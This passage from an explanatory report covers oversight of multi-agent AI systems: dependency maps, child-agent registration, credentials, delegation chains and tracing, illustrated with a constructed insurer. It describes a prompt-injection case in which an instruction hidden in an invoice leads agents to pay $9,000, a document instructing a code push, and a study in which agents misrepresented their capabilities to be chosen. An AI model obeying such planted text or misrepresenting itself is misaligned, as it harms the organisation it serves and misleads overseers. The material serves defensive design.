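Trusera produced the longest list, mostly of models, software packages and similar items. Drako found agents, tools and prompts. According to the paper's text, Drako gave no explicit links between them, although the results table lists 107 relationships of some kind for it. Of Cisco's 22 relationships, 20 connected an agent to its model. An overseer could use any of these lists to check for a component with a known flaw, but could hardly use them to see how a fault would spread.

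AgentFlow's result also looks less complete on closer inspection. Only 50 of its 1,008 relationships connect one agent to another. It found 784 agents in 98 projects, an average of eight per project, so one might expect more links between agents. Many of the agents may work separately, or AgentFlow may have missed links, and the published counts don't show which. It also recorded only 254 links between agents and models, so at least 530 agents have no model listed. An overseer would need another way to find out which agents a faulty model affects.

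*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a bill of materials in the form of a graph, covering what agents read and write and how effects pass from one agent to another. Some of this information exists only after the agents have run, so the proposal overlaps with run records.

### Links that developers declare

AgentFlow works only on Python programs built with the five frameworks, and its developers have to update it as the frameworks change. It also excludes finished products such as Claude Code. For agents that it can't read, an organisation can ask the people who build them to declare the links.

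*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public registry where each agent has a manifest, a structured file that software can check. The manifest lists the agent's identifier, capabilities, required permissions, communication protocols, the components it depends on and its current status. The registry stores each version of the manifest unchanged. A separate log, which users can add to but not edit, records every change of status, such as a publisher withdrawing an agent, with its time and reason.

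AgentFlow lacks this dated history because it analyses the code as it stands on one day. A manifest can also describe an agent whose code is secret. However, a manifest contains what its publisher chose to enter, whereas AgentFlow examines what the program does. Pautsch and colleagues propose checking each manifest's format on publication and attaching test evidence to its claims, but a correctly formatted manifest can still leave out a dependency.

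AgentHub is a prototype, and so far its developers have tested only how well a search finds the right agent. With eight agents and 24 queries, the best text search ranked the right agent first 83% of the time. Adding interviews with the candidate agents lowered this to 74%, although the right agent was in the top three more often. In this test, Pautsch and colleagues observed that agents could misrepresent their capabilities to be chosen. They have not yet tested whether the declared dependencies are accurate, as a relationship map would require.

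AWS also asks teams to declare an agent's dependencies when they register it, and to update the declaration when those dependencies change. It suggests sending tool calls through its own gateway, which automatically records the tools each agent uses. AWS sells the gateway, but combining the two records makes sense because any differences between them show the overseer which entries to check.

A more direct solution is to make the declaration part of the program. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (2025) describes a common format for defining agents and workflows so that several frameworks can run them. The framework creates the links between agents from the same file that describes them, so the description is less likely to differ from the running system.

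### Templates with bounds

Code and declarations can show that an agent may create others, but not how many it will create, what it will tell them or which files they will share. In tools such as Codex, the model determines these details during the run.

An overseer can still record what such child agents are allowed to do. The map then contains a template for each kind of child, with limits on its tools, number, lifetime and depth (how many generations of children can descend from the first agent). When a child starts, the software adds a dated entry listing the child's own identifier, its template and its parent.

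Some developers already set such limits. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small language models, allows at most three levels of nesting and five child agents at once by default. Children inherit their parent's tools unless the developer changes the setting. *AgentSpawn* (2026) proposes a limit of three levels, counting the first parent, and a maximum of 30 minutes per child.

The wording of a limit can change how many agents it allows. "Five at once" allows at most five active children if it applies to the whole run, but up to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 if it applies to each parent and three generations of children are possible. A limit on how many run at once also does not limit the total over the run, which for Claude Code on LoopsBench was more than five times the peak. A template should therefore give both the maximum at once and the maximum in total.

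A written limit constrains agents only if the software that starts them enforces it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a program that searches code for loops in which agents could repeat costly actions or keep making changes, and checks whether an effective limit covers each loop. According to the paper, earlier analysis tools did not check for this.

The insurer could allow one child of each of the four kinds per claim, limit each child to three minutes and forbid children from creating children. At 500 claims a day, this caps the total at 2,000 children and their combined running time at 100 hours, twice the usual 50. If claims arrive evenly, no more than eight children should ever be running at once, so a ninth would be a sign that something had gone wrong. If each of these four children could create four of its own, a claim could involve 20 children, and the daily maximum would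 rise to 10,000.

### The insurer's map

The insurer's map is short enough to write out because it lists templates instead of individual child agents. The two managers and the start date were added to the constructed example.

Nodes:

- **Permanent agents:** intake, assessment and payment
- **Child templates:** policy reader, invoice reader, history reader and photo reader
- **Shared medium:** the claims file
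- **Common dependency:** the base model
- **People:** the claims manager and the finance manager

Links, all in force since 1 September 2026:

- The assessment agent creates at most one child from each template per claim, for up to three minutes.
- It delegates to each child the authority to read one kind of document.
- It sends each child instructions, and the child sends back a finding.
- The three permanent agents read and write the claims file.
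- All three permanent agents and all four kinds of child rely on the base model.
- The payment agent answers to the finance manager, and all the others answer to the claims manager.

This comes to 11 nodes and 36 links, counting reading and writing separately. The count includes only the links the insurer's developers know about, and finding the others takes different methods.

The map shows how far a fault could spread. An error in the photo reader's template can pass to the assessment agent, then into the claims file, and from there to the payment and intake agents. The map also shows that the assessment agent creates every child agent, so the employee has one place to stop new ones.

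The map is less helpful for tracing the midnight payment back to its cause. The intake and assessment agents can both affect the payment agent through the claims file, and all four kinds of child agent can affect it through the assessment agent, so the map doesn't rule any of them out. To narrow the search, the employee has to know which individual agents worked on that claim and what each did.

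## Identifying short-lived agents when they are created

The four child agents that worked on the midnight claim stopped long before the employee began investigating, so the insurer can identify them only if its software recorded them while they existed. One way to do this is by scanning, which means checking at intervals which agents are running.

### What a scan can see

On average, about two of the insurer's 2,000 daily child agents are alive at any moment, so one scan a day sees about two of them. An hourly scan catches a particular child only if it happens during that child's 90 seconds. The chance of that is

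90 ÷ 3,600 = 0.025

or 2.5%. Over a day, hourly scans would find about 50 children and miss the other 1,950. If the four children on a claim run at the same time, the scans would find all four for 12 or 13 claims and none for the rest. To be sure of catching every child, the insurer would have to scan at least every 90 seconds, or 960 times a day. The three permanent agents would appear in every scan, so the results could look complete even though they left out nearly all the agents.

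A guide from SC Media recommends recording an agent when it is created, because it may finish before the next scan. The guide claims that short-lived agents account for most agent activity but offers no data.

Scans also draw on sources that give conflicting results. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) lists three: code that constructs an agent, a deployment that runs one, and a credential issued to one. For example, an agent may appear in the code but never run. Scans are still useful for finding long-lived agents that nobody registered.

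### Registering an agent as it starts

The software that starts a child agent has most of the information an overseer will want, including the child's parent and task. It can save this information before the child does anything.

Identifying an agent begins with its specification, before the agent is created. The insurer can review its four child templates, even though nobody can review 2,000 agents a day individually. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a registry, built on Amazon's AgentCore service, that records each new agent as a draft, along with its model, tools and owner. Software tests the agent and stores the scores in the registry. Other users can find the agent only after it has passed the tests and received approval, and it loses that status if its scores later fall too low.

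When the assessment agent creates a child from an approved template, the software issues an identifier that no other agent will ever have. Artis (2026), in *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing*, builds this identifier from the agent that created the child, the task and the instance. The record behind the identifier can hold more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends including the operator, the person or process that authorised the agent, its tools, the limits of its authority and its period of validity. The insurer's record for one invoice reader might contain:

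- Identifier: invoice-reader-212
- Specification: invoice reader, instructions version 3
- Parent: assessment agent
- Run: claim 212
- Task: read the invoices
- Responsible person: the claims manager
- Valid: 10:00:05 to 10:03:05

Another program could copy an identifier, so the child also needs a credential, such as a digitally signed token, to show to the systems it uses. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, describes a method in which the parent requests this token from a program called a broker. The broker checks the request against the maximum authority the application may grant. It then issues a token tied to a secret key that only the child has, so anyone who copies the token cannot use it without the key. Limiting a child to part of its parent's authority requires further rules about delegation.

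The credential should stop working when the task ends. Artis's tokens last five minutes by default. A child that needs longer can renew its token a limited number of times, but cannot gain permissions by renewing. An invoice reader finishes in 90 seconds, so a five-minute token would work for another three and a half minutes. The insurer's software could cancel the token as soon as the finding arrives, and set the expiry at three minutes, the template's limit, in case the cancellation fails.

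An agent's record has to be kept after its credential stops working. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, advises organisations to delete a retired agent's identity from every connected system so that it keeps no permissions. The insurer can do this and still keep a history of what the identity was and when it was valid. Artis stores this kind of history in a log where each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later changes detectable. With these records, the employee could look up the midnight claim at nine in the morning and find four identifiers.

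### Workload identity

The broker must distinguish a real invoice reader from another program that claims to be one. Workload identity makes this possible by identifying a running program, called a workload, from facts about it that the surrounding infrastructure can check. This avoids the need for a secret password, which somebody would have to store where the program could find it and others might find it too.

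The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is an open standard for workload identity. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources, consider it the most mature option for authenticating agents. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) explains how SPIRE, the standard's reference software, issues an identity:

1. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on. It can use a document from the cloud provider or a security chip, for example.
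2. A workload on that machine asks the helper for an identity.
3. The helper asks the operating system, or the platform that manages the machine's programs, what the workload is and where it is scheduled to run.
4. If the answers check out, the workload receives a signed identity document.

The helper that SPIRE's documentation calls an agent is not an AI agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent whose identity document is valid for only minutes and renews automatically.

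Systems that receive requests have to use this proof, relying on the identity that was authenticated for the connection. *Five Primitives* warns of a common mistake, in which a framework puts the caller's name in a message and the receiving system accepts it without proof. An agent could then choose whose identity to use.

SPIFFE establishes what a program is, and other software has to decide what the program may do. For example, Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) combines SPIFFE with a service that passes on the user's authority and with Kagenti, a program for managing agents. Otsuka and colleagues point out that workload identity proves that a trusted process is running but not what it will do next. An invoice reader that follows a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice keeps its valid identity.

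Workload identity can also be too coarse for child agents. If all four children on a claim run inside one process, SPIRE's checks identify only one workload. Running them in separate processes may not help, because many instances could share a name that describes a kind of agent, like the one in the procurement example. To tell the children apart, the software that starts them has to add an instance identifier to each name, as Artis does, or issue separate tokens itself. SPIFFE also depends on control of the infrastructure, which makes it harder to use between organisations.

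### One identity per specification, run or instance

An organisation can issue identities at three levels of detail. For the insurer, they compare as follows:

| One identity for each | Number at the insurer | What an overseer can establish | What remains unclear | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 7 in total | Which kind of agent acted and who answers for it | Which claim and which agent | A review whenever a developer makes a change |
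| Run | 500 a day | Which claim the action belonged to | Which agent on that claim acted | Every agent has to pass on the run's identifier |
| Instance | 2,000 a day, plus the 3 permanent agents | Exactly which agent acted, and when | Why it acted that way | A record and a credential for every child |

The insurer could usually do without separate instance identifiers. Each claim has at most one child of each kind, so the claim number and template together identify the child. But if an invoice reader fails and the assessment agent starts a replacement, both readers would have the same claim number and template. This method would not have worked at all in the seqtk run, where 20 children were built from the same template.

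*Five Primitives* describes a similar way to reduce storage. Its platform runs a few kinds of agent for each customer, so software can work out an agent's identifier from the customer and the kind of agent without storing a separate entry. This is sensible for permanent agents, but two short-lived agents of the same kind working for the same customer would get the same identifier.

Reid and colleagues want identifiers that distinguish individual instances as well as types and models, so that investigators can attribute actions to one of several otherwise identical agents. They also want each identifier linked to a named owner who answers for the agent's configuration and behaviour.

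In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) had already proposed IDs for individual instances of AI systems. They defined an instance by its context and initial user, so it was roughly one chat session. They compared its ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular aircraft and can be used to look up its maintenance history. In their basic version, the ID has one part for the system and another for the instance. It links to the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

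Chan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam. The agent creates sub-agents, perhaps through several AI companies, and each sub-agent makes calls through a telephone service that records the sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could trace network addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time.

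They also discuss what should count as a new instance. They tentatively suggest that a saved session keep its ID when a user reloads it. If a user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch should get its own ID with a link to the original. By the same logic, a Codex child agent would keep its ID when its parent resumes it, and a copy made from its saved context would get a new one.

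Chan and colleagues warn that an AI company may not notice every new instance, because a user's own software can combine several instances into a new system. A user can also break the link between two instances by copying text from one to the other by hand. The insurer can track new instances more easily because its own software starts every child. IDs also carry privacy risks, because an instance's history can reveal its user's identity. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experimentation with IDs, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people, and would still allow agents without IDs to use services.

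South puts more emphasis on adapting existing identity standards. South expects companies will most likely begin by adding the agent's model, provider and version to service accounts, which are accounts that belong to programs. According to the white paper, current logs often record an agent's action as if the user had carried it out. South wants the log to name both the person who authorised the action and the instance that performed it.

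Reid and colleagues, who refer readers to South's paper, think that mature standards can already link agents to the people responsible for them. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no current technology or regulation closes the main gaps in agent identity, and they call for foundational research. These claims are compatible because Reid and colleagues are discussing an organisation that controls all its own agents, whereas Otsuka and colleagues include harder problems, such as checking an agent's intentions and tracing responsibility through several handoffs. The insurer needs to solve only the easier problem to identify its child agents.

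Many organisations do not yet give agents their own identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having independent identities and 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

### How long credentials outlast the work

Artis estimates how much exposure an organisation creates by giving agents credentials that last longer than their tasks. In the example, 100 agents work at the same time, each task takes two minutes and each credential lasts 15 minutes. A thief could therefore use a stolen credential for 13 minutes after the work had finished. With 1,000 cycles a day, the Cloud Security Alliance article gives a total of 21,666 agent-hours:

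100 × 1,000 × 13 ÷ 60 ≈ 21,667

The multiplication is right apart from the rounding, but the example is impossible as described. Each of the 100 agents would need 2,000 minutes to complete 1,000 two-minute tasks, and a day has only 1,440. An agent working without a break could complete 720 tasks a day, which would reduce the total to 15,600 hours.

*Ephemeral Agent Credentialing* mentions 1,000 invocations per day when describing the same example. If that is the number for the whole system, the exposure is about 217 hours, a hundredth of the published total. The basic problem is real under any of these readings, but the published total should not be used to justify a budget.

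The same method gives more useful numbers for the insurer:

| Credential lasts | Unused time per child | Total for 2,000 children |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13.5 minutes | 450 hours a day |
| 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | About 117 hours a day |
| 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 50 hours a day |
| Until the task ends | None | None |

Total hours are still a poor measure of risk. If all 2,000 child agents shared one permanent password, it would add at most 24 hours a day to the total, but a thief could use it at any time to reach everything that any of them could reach. The insurer should therefore consider what each credential gives access to as well as how long it lasts.

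### What registration costs

The published measurements suggest that issuing an identity can add little overhead, though they come from small tests. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents a protocol in which the parent generates a pair of cryptographic keys for each short-lived child. The public key becomes the child's identifier. The parent then adds a signed statement to its own token, giving the child narrower permissions, typically for a few minutes.

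Creating a simple token took less than 0.1 milliseconds on a laptop. Prakash also timed a full run in which one agent passed work to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Creating, passing on and checking the tokens took 2.35 milliseconds of an average run of 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%. At that rate, 2,000 child agents a day would add less than five seconds of processing in total.

Prakash repeated this run only ten times. The protocol lets a parent create a child's identity without registering it anywhere, which saves time but means an overseer might not learn about a child until it used its token. The insurer would have to add a step to save a record in a central register, and Prakash's figures cover the tokens but not the time this step would take.

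Prakash argues that SPIFFE issues identity documents too slowly for short-lived agents, but did not measure this. HashiCorp, which sells software that supports SPIFFE, claims in *SPIFFE securing the identity of agentic AI and non human actors* that SPIFFE identities can keep pace with agents that start and stop quickly. An organisation could largely avoid the issue by using SPIFFE for the long-running program that starts its agents and lighter tokens for the agents themselves.

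Some designs are clearly slower. *AgentDID* (2026), which uses a blockchain, reports about 6.5 seconds for each identity authentication, or 7% of an invoice-reading agent's lifetime. Storage is less of a concern, because each credential takes up 1.23 kilobytes, so 2,000 of them would need about 2.5 megabytes a day.

Other parts of these proposals exist only as designs. Artis calls the pattern "production-ready", and an accompanying program, AgentWrit, can already register agents, issue and cancel tokens, and keep a log that shows tampering. Proof of which model and code an agent is running is still a planned feature, so AgentWrit could identify an invoice reader but not prove that it was running the approved version.

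No one appears to have published a measurement of how many short-lived agents a working system registers. Identities also help little if the systems that agents use don't check them. Prakash cites a scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for this purpose. None of the servers had authentication.

### Signs that registration is failing

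The easiest failure to spot is a shared credential. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* traces the problem to companies that treat agents as ordinary service accounts. Developers write long-lasting credentials into configuration files, and nobody reviews the permissions afterwards. Artis suggests comparing the number of agents that run each day with the number of identities they use. At the insurer, obvious signs would be 2,000 agent starts under one account, or one credential being used to read documents for several claims at once.

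Another failure comes from pools of accounts that an organisation creates in advance, which save time when agents start but can outlive their use. SC Media describes marketing agents that still had permission to change a database months after their campaign had ended. The signs are accounts with no recent activity, accounts whose named owner has left the company, and any use of a credential after its task has finished. An orphaned agent, one that keeps running after its parent agent has stopped, can leave similar log entries, so an overseer has to check whether anything is still running.

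Agents may also start faster than the register can record them. In the seqtk run, Kimi Code started 20 child agents in 11 seconds. If a register recorded them one at a time and took 6.5 seconds for each, the time an authentication took in *AgentDID*, it would need 130 seconds for all 20. The last child to start would wait about 119 seconds, which is longer than one of the insurer's child agents runs. The software can make each child wait, which slows the work, or let it start first and register it later. In the second case, the log will include actions that agents took before they were registered, or under identifiers that are not in the register.

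Making registration easier can fill the register with useless entries. South describes how the Model Context Protocol let any program register itself and receive credentials. This was convenient, but it produced many entries with no link to a developer or organisation. An overseer should check that each entry names a parent and a responsible person.

Comparing three counts each day would catch many of these problems. At the end of a normal day, the insurer should have 2,000 child agents in its log of starts, 2,000 in its register and 2,000 expired or cancelled credentials. A start with no registration means a child bypassed the register, and a registered child with no expired or cancelled credential may still have one that works.

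## Passing authority from a parent agent to its children

The insurer's register can show that the assessment agent created invoice-reader-212, but not what the invoice reader was allowed to do. The employee investigating the midnight payment needs both facts to establish who authorised it.

Authority starts with a principal, here the insurer, which acts through its claims manager. The claims manager authorises the assessment agent, which authorises the invoice reader. These steps form a delegation chain. The invoice reader takes instructions from the assessment agent, but it still acts for the insurer.

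### The containment rule

A child's permissions should be a subset of its parent's, cut down to what the task requires. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper with no experiments, states part of this rule formally. People, agents and tools are the nodes of a delegation graph. Each edge is an act of delegation that transfers goals, context, authority and accountability. If agent i delegates to agent j, then

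permitted(j) ⊆ granted(i → j)

This keeps the child within its grant. The grant must also lie within the parent's own permissions. As Ferreira puts it, authority can shrink along a chain of agents but cannot grow. If several parties set hard limits, the child may do only what all of them allow.

A grant covers more than a list of permitted actions. *DelegateGuard* (2026) also compares the purpose of the task, the kinds of data involved and the places where the agent may send results. The number of further handoffs allowed must fall at each step. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds the budget and the expiry time. Under *Mandato* (2026), if an action needs a person's confirmation, a parent cannot let its child take it automatically.

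For claim 212, a constructed chain might look like this:

| Who | May read | May write or send | May create | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims manager | All documents on every claim | Any entry in the claims file; emails to customers and garages | Any approved agent | Someone else takes over |
| Assessment agent, for claim 212 | The policy, invoices, earlier claims and photographs | The amount owed on claim 212 | One child of each kind | 10:30:00 |
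| Invoice reader | The invoices | A finding, to the assessment agent only | Nothing | 10:03:05 |

Suppose a page is missing from the garage's invoice, and the assessment agent asks to start the invoice reader with permission to email the garage. The assessment agent does not have that permission itself, so the software must refuse the request before the invoice reader starts. The claims manager has the permission and could grant it directly. *AOS* requires a new grant like this whenever an agent needs more authority than its parent has.

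A request to let the invoice reader see the photographs would satisfy the subset rule, because the assessment agent can read them. The software should still refuse it, since reading invoices doesn't require photographs. A parent could copy nearly all its permissions to every child without breaking the subset rule, so much of the protection comes from limiting each child's permissions to what its task requires.

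Choosing each child's permissions is harder to automate. The insurer can use templates because it knows its four kinds of child in advance. When a model invents tasks during a run, something has to choose the permissions for each one. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes systems that match permissions to the meaning of the task. Cryptography can then stop a child from widening its permissions, but it can't show that the original choice was right.

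Zhou and Zhang also point out that the permissions a task requires depend on the plan. If the assessment agent decides to send the photographs to an outside valuation service, it needs permission to disclose them. A child could perhaps have examined the photographs without disclosing them. Removing the permissions that the agent's chosen plan doesn't need would not reveal this alternative.

The software also has to determine which of two permissions is narrower. In an example from *AOS*, "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records", but a program can work this out only if somebody has defined how cases relate to records.

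### Carrying the chain in a token

Many organisations already use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without knowing the user's password. The application receives a token with a scope, which defines what the application may do. An extension called token exchange (RFC 8693) can be used to pass authority from one agent to another. An agent presents a token for the party it is acting for, and can present another for itself. The authorisation server then issues a new token, which can have a narrower scope.

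The invoice reader's token might contain the following, with the scope and expiry time simplified:

```
{
  "sub": "claims-manager",
  "scope": "read-invoices-claim-212",
  "exp": "10:03:05",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-reader-212",
    "act": { "sub": "assessment-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first `sub` field identifies the claims manager, whose authority the agent is using. The outer `act` field identifies the agent acting now, and the inner one identifies the agent that acted before it. Each further handoff adds another layer to the record.

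Under the standard, the inner entries are for information only. A system deciding whether to allow a request considers the claims manager and the invoice reader, but not the assessment agent. The nested record therefore helps an investigator reconstruct the chain but does not enforce containment, which the authorisation server has to do when it issues the token.

In *Mandato*, each handoff adds a signed document, and the receiving system must verify every signature and every reduction in authority before it accepts the last document. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose tokens that each agent in the chain can restrict further, for example to one folder or to reading only. Similarly, in Prakash's protocol, a parent signs narrower permissions for its child.

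Restrictions can also get lost between systems. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the credential made from it contains only a general permission to send mail. The mail service therefore accepts the credential even if the agent sends the summary to Bob. The insurer would have the same problem if its document store recognised only a permission to "read documents" and could not limit it to claim 212.

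### Checking each action

A token's contents do not change after the server issues it. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that this makes tokens alone a poor fit for agents, whose actions and circumstances change during a task. In their design, software intercepts each action and checks with a central service whether the agent may take it at that moment.

Suppose the claims manager suspects fraud on claim 212 at 10:01 and withdraws access to the claim's documents. With a check at each action, the invoice reader's next request fails. If the document store checked only the token, this child agent could keep reading until 10:03:05.

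A withdrawal of authority can take time to reach every system. *AOS* would record the longest acceptable delay with each delegation and require a live check for high-risk actions. Zhou and Zhang add that a withdrawal has limited effect on what has already happened. It blocks future reads, but the invoice reader's context still contains the invoices it has opened. A request already sent to another company may still go through.

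An agent can also receive authority from more than one parent. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authority remains valid. Withdrawing one parent's authority therefore doesn't interrupt the agent's work for the other.

An agent can also gain permissions during a task. In *L3M* (2026), the software that runs the agents checks a later grant against whoever issued it, which may be a grandparent. If the claims manager gave the invoice reader permission to email the garage, the invoice reader would legitimately have a permission that its parent lacked. An overseer who compared it only with its parent would report a violation. The map's separate entry for delegation would show that the permission came from the claims manager.

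### The confused deputy

An agent that lacks a permission may be able to get another agent to use that permission on its behalf. This is called the confused deputy problem, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy.

Suppose a garage hides a sentence in its invoice stating that the insurer has approved the claim for $9,000. The invoice reader cannot pay anyone, but it can repeat the sentence in its finding. The assessment agent then enters $9,000 in the claims file, and the payment agent sends the money. Each agent uses only its own permissions, but the payment agent is the confused deputy because it uses its authority for the garage's purposes.

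Language models are prone to this partly because their instructions and the material they work on arrive together as text, and the model has to judge which sentences are instructions. Tomašev and colleagues add that models tend to follow instructions and please whoever is asking, so an agent may be reluctant to challenge a request from a person or another agent.

They borrow a term from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without much thought. They argue that for current models, this zone includes any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. As chains get longer, small misunderstandings can then pass from agent to agent unquestioned. This explanation is plausible, but their paper reports no experiments that test it.

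Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them. They warn that people asked to confirm too many requests may start approving them without reading carefully.

Another defence is to limit which sources can authorise an action. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that helps an agent choose within its authority and a decision that extends that authority. A company directory can supply Alice's address, but a retrieved document cannot add Bob as a recipient. Restricting the format of an answer isn't enough, because a source that can answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a draft is approved for release could still cause confidential data to be released.

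The insurer could accept amounts from the invoice reader but approvals only from the claims manager. To apply this rule, the payment agent would have to check who made each entry in the claims file and on what authority. The agents exchange no tokens through the file, so the file would have to store that information with each entry.

### An authorisation graph and its cost

Ibrahim and Li of Huawei describe a graph of users, agents, sessions, scopes and resources. A session is a live instance of an agent working under a delegation, and a scope is an area of the organisation, such as a project, in which the session is active.

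An agent may open a document only while a chain of valid delegations leads to it from a person who may open the document, and the agent has an active session in a scope that covers the document. For example, Bob can view a folder and delegates to an agent for an hour. The agent's session is in the engineering scope, which covers the folder, so the agent can view the folder too. The agent loses access when the hour ends or someone removes its session from the scope.

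The graph adds these conditions to the organisation's existing access rules. Ibrahim and Li prove that people's own access stays the same, and that an agent can have a permission only while at least one person has it, with a valid chain from that person to the agent and a matching session. The proofs assume that the organisation has set up its rules correctly, and they cover only resources whose access goes through the check.

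The proofs do not show that a child's permissions stay within its parent's. The two conditions concern the person at the start of the chain and the agent's own session, but not the parent's permissions. If the invoice reader had a session covering every claim and its parent, the assessment agent, had one covering only claim 212, the invoice reader could read documents that the assessment agent couldn't. The insurer would have to prevent this when it opened the child's session or set conditions on the delegation. Ibrahim and Li leave formally treating the narrowing of scopes to future work.

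The graph also gives only partial protection against a confused deputy. In another of their examples, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which gives one agent permission to read documents and can give another permission to change code. A document contains a malicious instruction to push the code to production. The check would block the reading agent from doing this because it lacks permission. But if the planning agent believed the reading agent's report and delegated the push to the coding agent, the check would pass, because the coding agent's permission would trace back to Alice through a valid chain.

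Ibrahim and Li measured the cost on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. They ran 13 tests of 1,000 operations each on a machine with a laptop processor and 16 GB of memory. The smallest and largest tests of each kind gave these results:

| Test | Users | Agents | Stored relations, with agents | Median check, without and with agents | Increase in mean check time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
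| Drive, smallest | 20 | 8 | About 150 | 1.97 and 2.17 ms | 10% |
| Drive, largest | 1,000 | 500 | About 786,000 | 5.3 and 6.8 ms | 120% |
| Slack, smallest | 50 | 5 | About 120 | 2.0 and 2.0 ms | 1% |
| Slack, largest | 1,200 | 300 | About 387,000 | 3.7 and 4.5 ms | 116% |

The mean rose much more than the median in the largest tests, so a minority of checks must have become far slower. Adding a delegation and a session took a median of 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds, depending on the test. At 9.4 milliseconds each, the insurer's 2,000 child agents would require about 19 seconds of processing a day.

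Some of the slowdown may come from updates to the graph, which made up a fifth of the operations in the tests with agents. The tests without agents consisted only of checks. The chains were also short, with at most two handoffs after the first agent. The tests suggest that checking every action is practical for an organisation with a few hundred agents, but they don't cover thousands of agents starting and stopping.

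### Answering for agents further down the chain

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a chain in which agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C. A may have no agreement with C and no way to monitor it. They propose that B check C's work and sign a report on it. A would then check B's own work and verify that B had checked C's. A would hold B liable, and B would seek compensation from C.

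In a long chain, the person who made the original request can't reasonably check every agent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for new authority. They would also restrict which permissions an agent can pass on, because an agent that can use a permission safely may not be able to judge whether another agent can. The agent might need a third party's approval to pass a permission on.

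Much of this proposal is designed for markets in which agents make contracts and put down deposits. The insurer's situation is simpler because a single organisation controls every agent, as in the internal claims-processing system that Reid and colleagues use as an example. The assessment agent has no money of its own to compensate anyone, so liability stays with the insurer. Signed reports could still help an investigator, but they are only as reliable as the parent's checks. If the assessment agent failed to detect a false finding, it would sign off on it too.

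### Several children sharing one limit

Containment limits each child separately. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent authorised to buy one item delegates to two children and allows each to buy one. Neither child exceeds its limit, but together they can buy two items.

The insurer would face the same problem if it let the assessment agent spend $200 per claim on outside valuations. The agent could give the invoice reader and the photo reader a limit of $200 each, and they could then spend $400 between them. *AOS* prevents this by requiring that the children's budgets add up to no more than the parent's remaining budget. In *L3M*, a parent lends part of its budget to each child, and the software rejects any loan larger than what the parent has left.

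If the children draw on a shared budget instead, the software has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise both children could see $200 available and each spend it.

If the photo reader orders a valuation and the connection times out, the order may or may not have gone through, so the money has to stay reserved until the supplier confirms whether it did. Ordinary software can safely repeat the order with the same identifier, provided the supplier recognises duplicates. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the order, splitting it or using another tool, so the identifier no longer matches.

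Budgets can limit money, time and the number of agents, but they don't prevent harmful combinations of permitted actions. Someone could also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts and give each to a different child. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the harmful purpose may become visible only when the results are combined. Bounded Agents, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps a history of each session and blocks prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee holds only if someone has specified adequate restrictions and the system decides on requests one at a time.

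### Authorised but not intended

Suppose the customer in the midnight case was due $480, but the payment agent, which had a limit of $10,000, sent $4,800. The chain leads back to the finance manager, and every permission check passes. The employee knows that the payment was authorised, but nobody at the insurer meant to pay that amount.

Ferreira traces some failures of this kind to the point where an agent turns its principal's mandate into goals, limits and priorities. These may differ from what the principal meant, and any difference affects everything the agent does afterwards. For example, the finance manager may have wanted the agent to pay valid claims promptly and correctly, but if the agent's limits specify only a maximum of $10,000, they don't require the payment to match the amount due.

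Ferreira also distinguishes exceeding authority from "agency loss", in which an agent stays within its authority but serves the principal less well than another permitted action would have. Permission checks can catch only an agent that exceeds its authority. To detect agency loss, the insurer needs independent evidence of what the right action was. For the midnight payment, a simple program could compare the amount with the invoices and the policy's terms. It would be much harder for such a program to check whether the damage was accidental.

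## Recording a run and finding what caused a failure

The insurer's records now show which four child agents worked on the midnight claim and what authority each had, but not how a debt of $480 became a payment of $4,800. To find that out, the employee needs a trace, a record of the steps in one run that shows which step started which.

### How a trace is built

Long before AI agents, engineers used traces to follow a customer's request through the many programs that help answer it. Each program writes a record, called a span, for every step it performs. The span contains identifiers for the run, the step, and the step that started it, along with the start and end times. When one program calls another, it sends its identifiers with the request, and the second program copies them into its own record.

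A constructed trace of the midnight claim might look like this:

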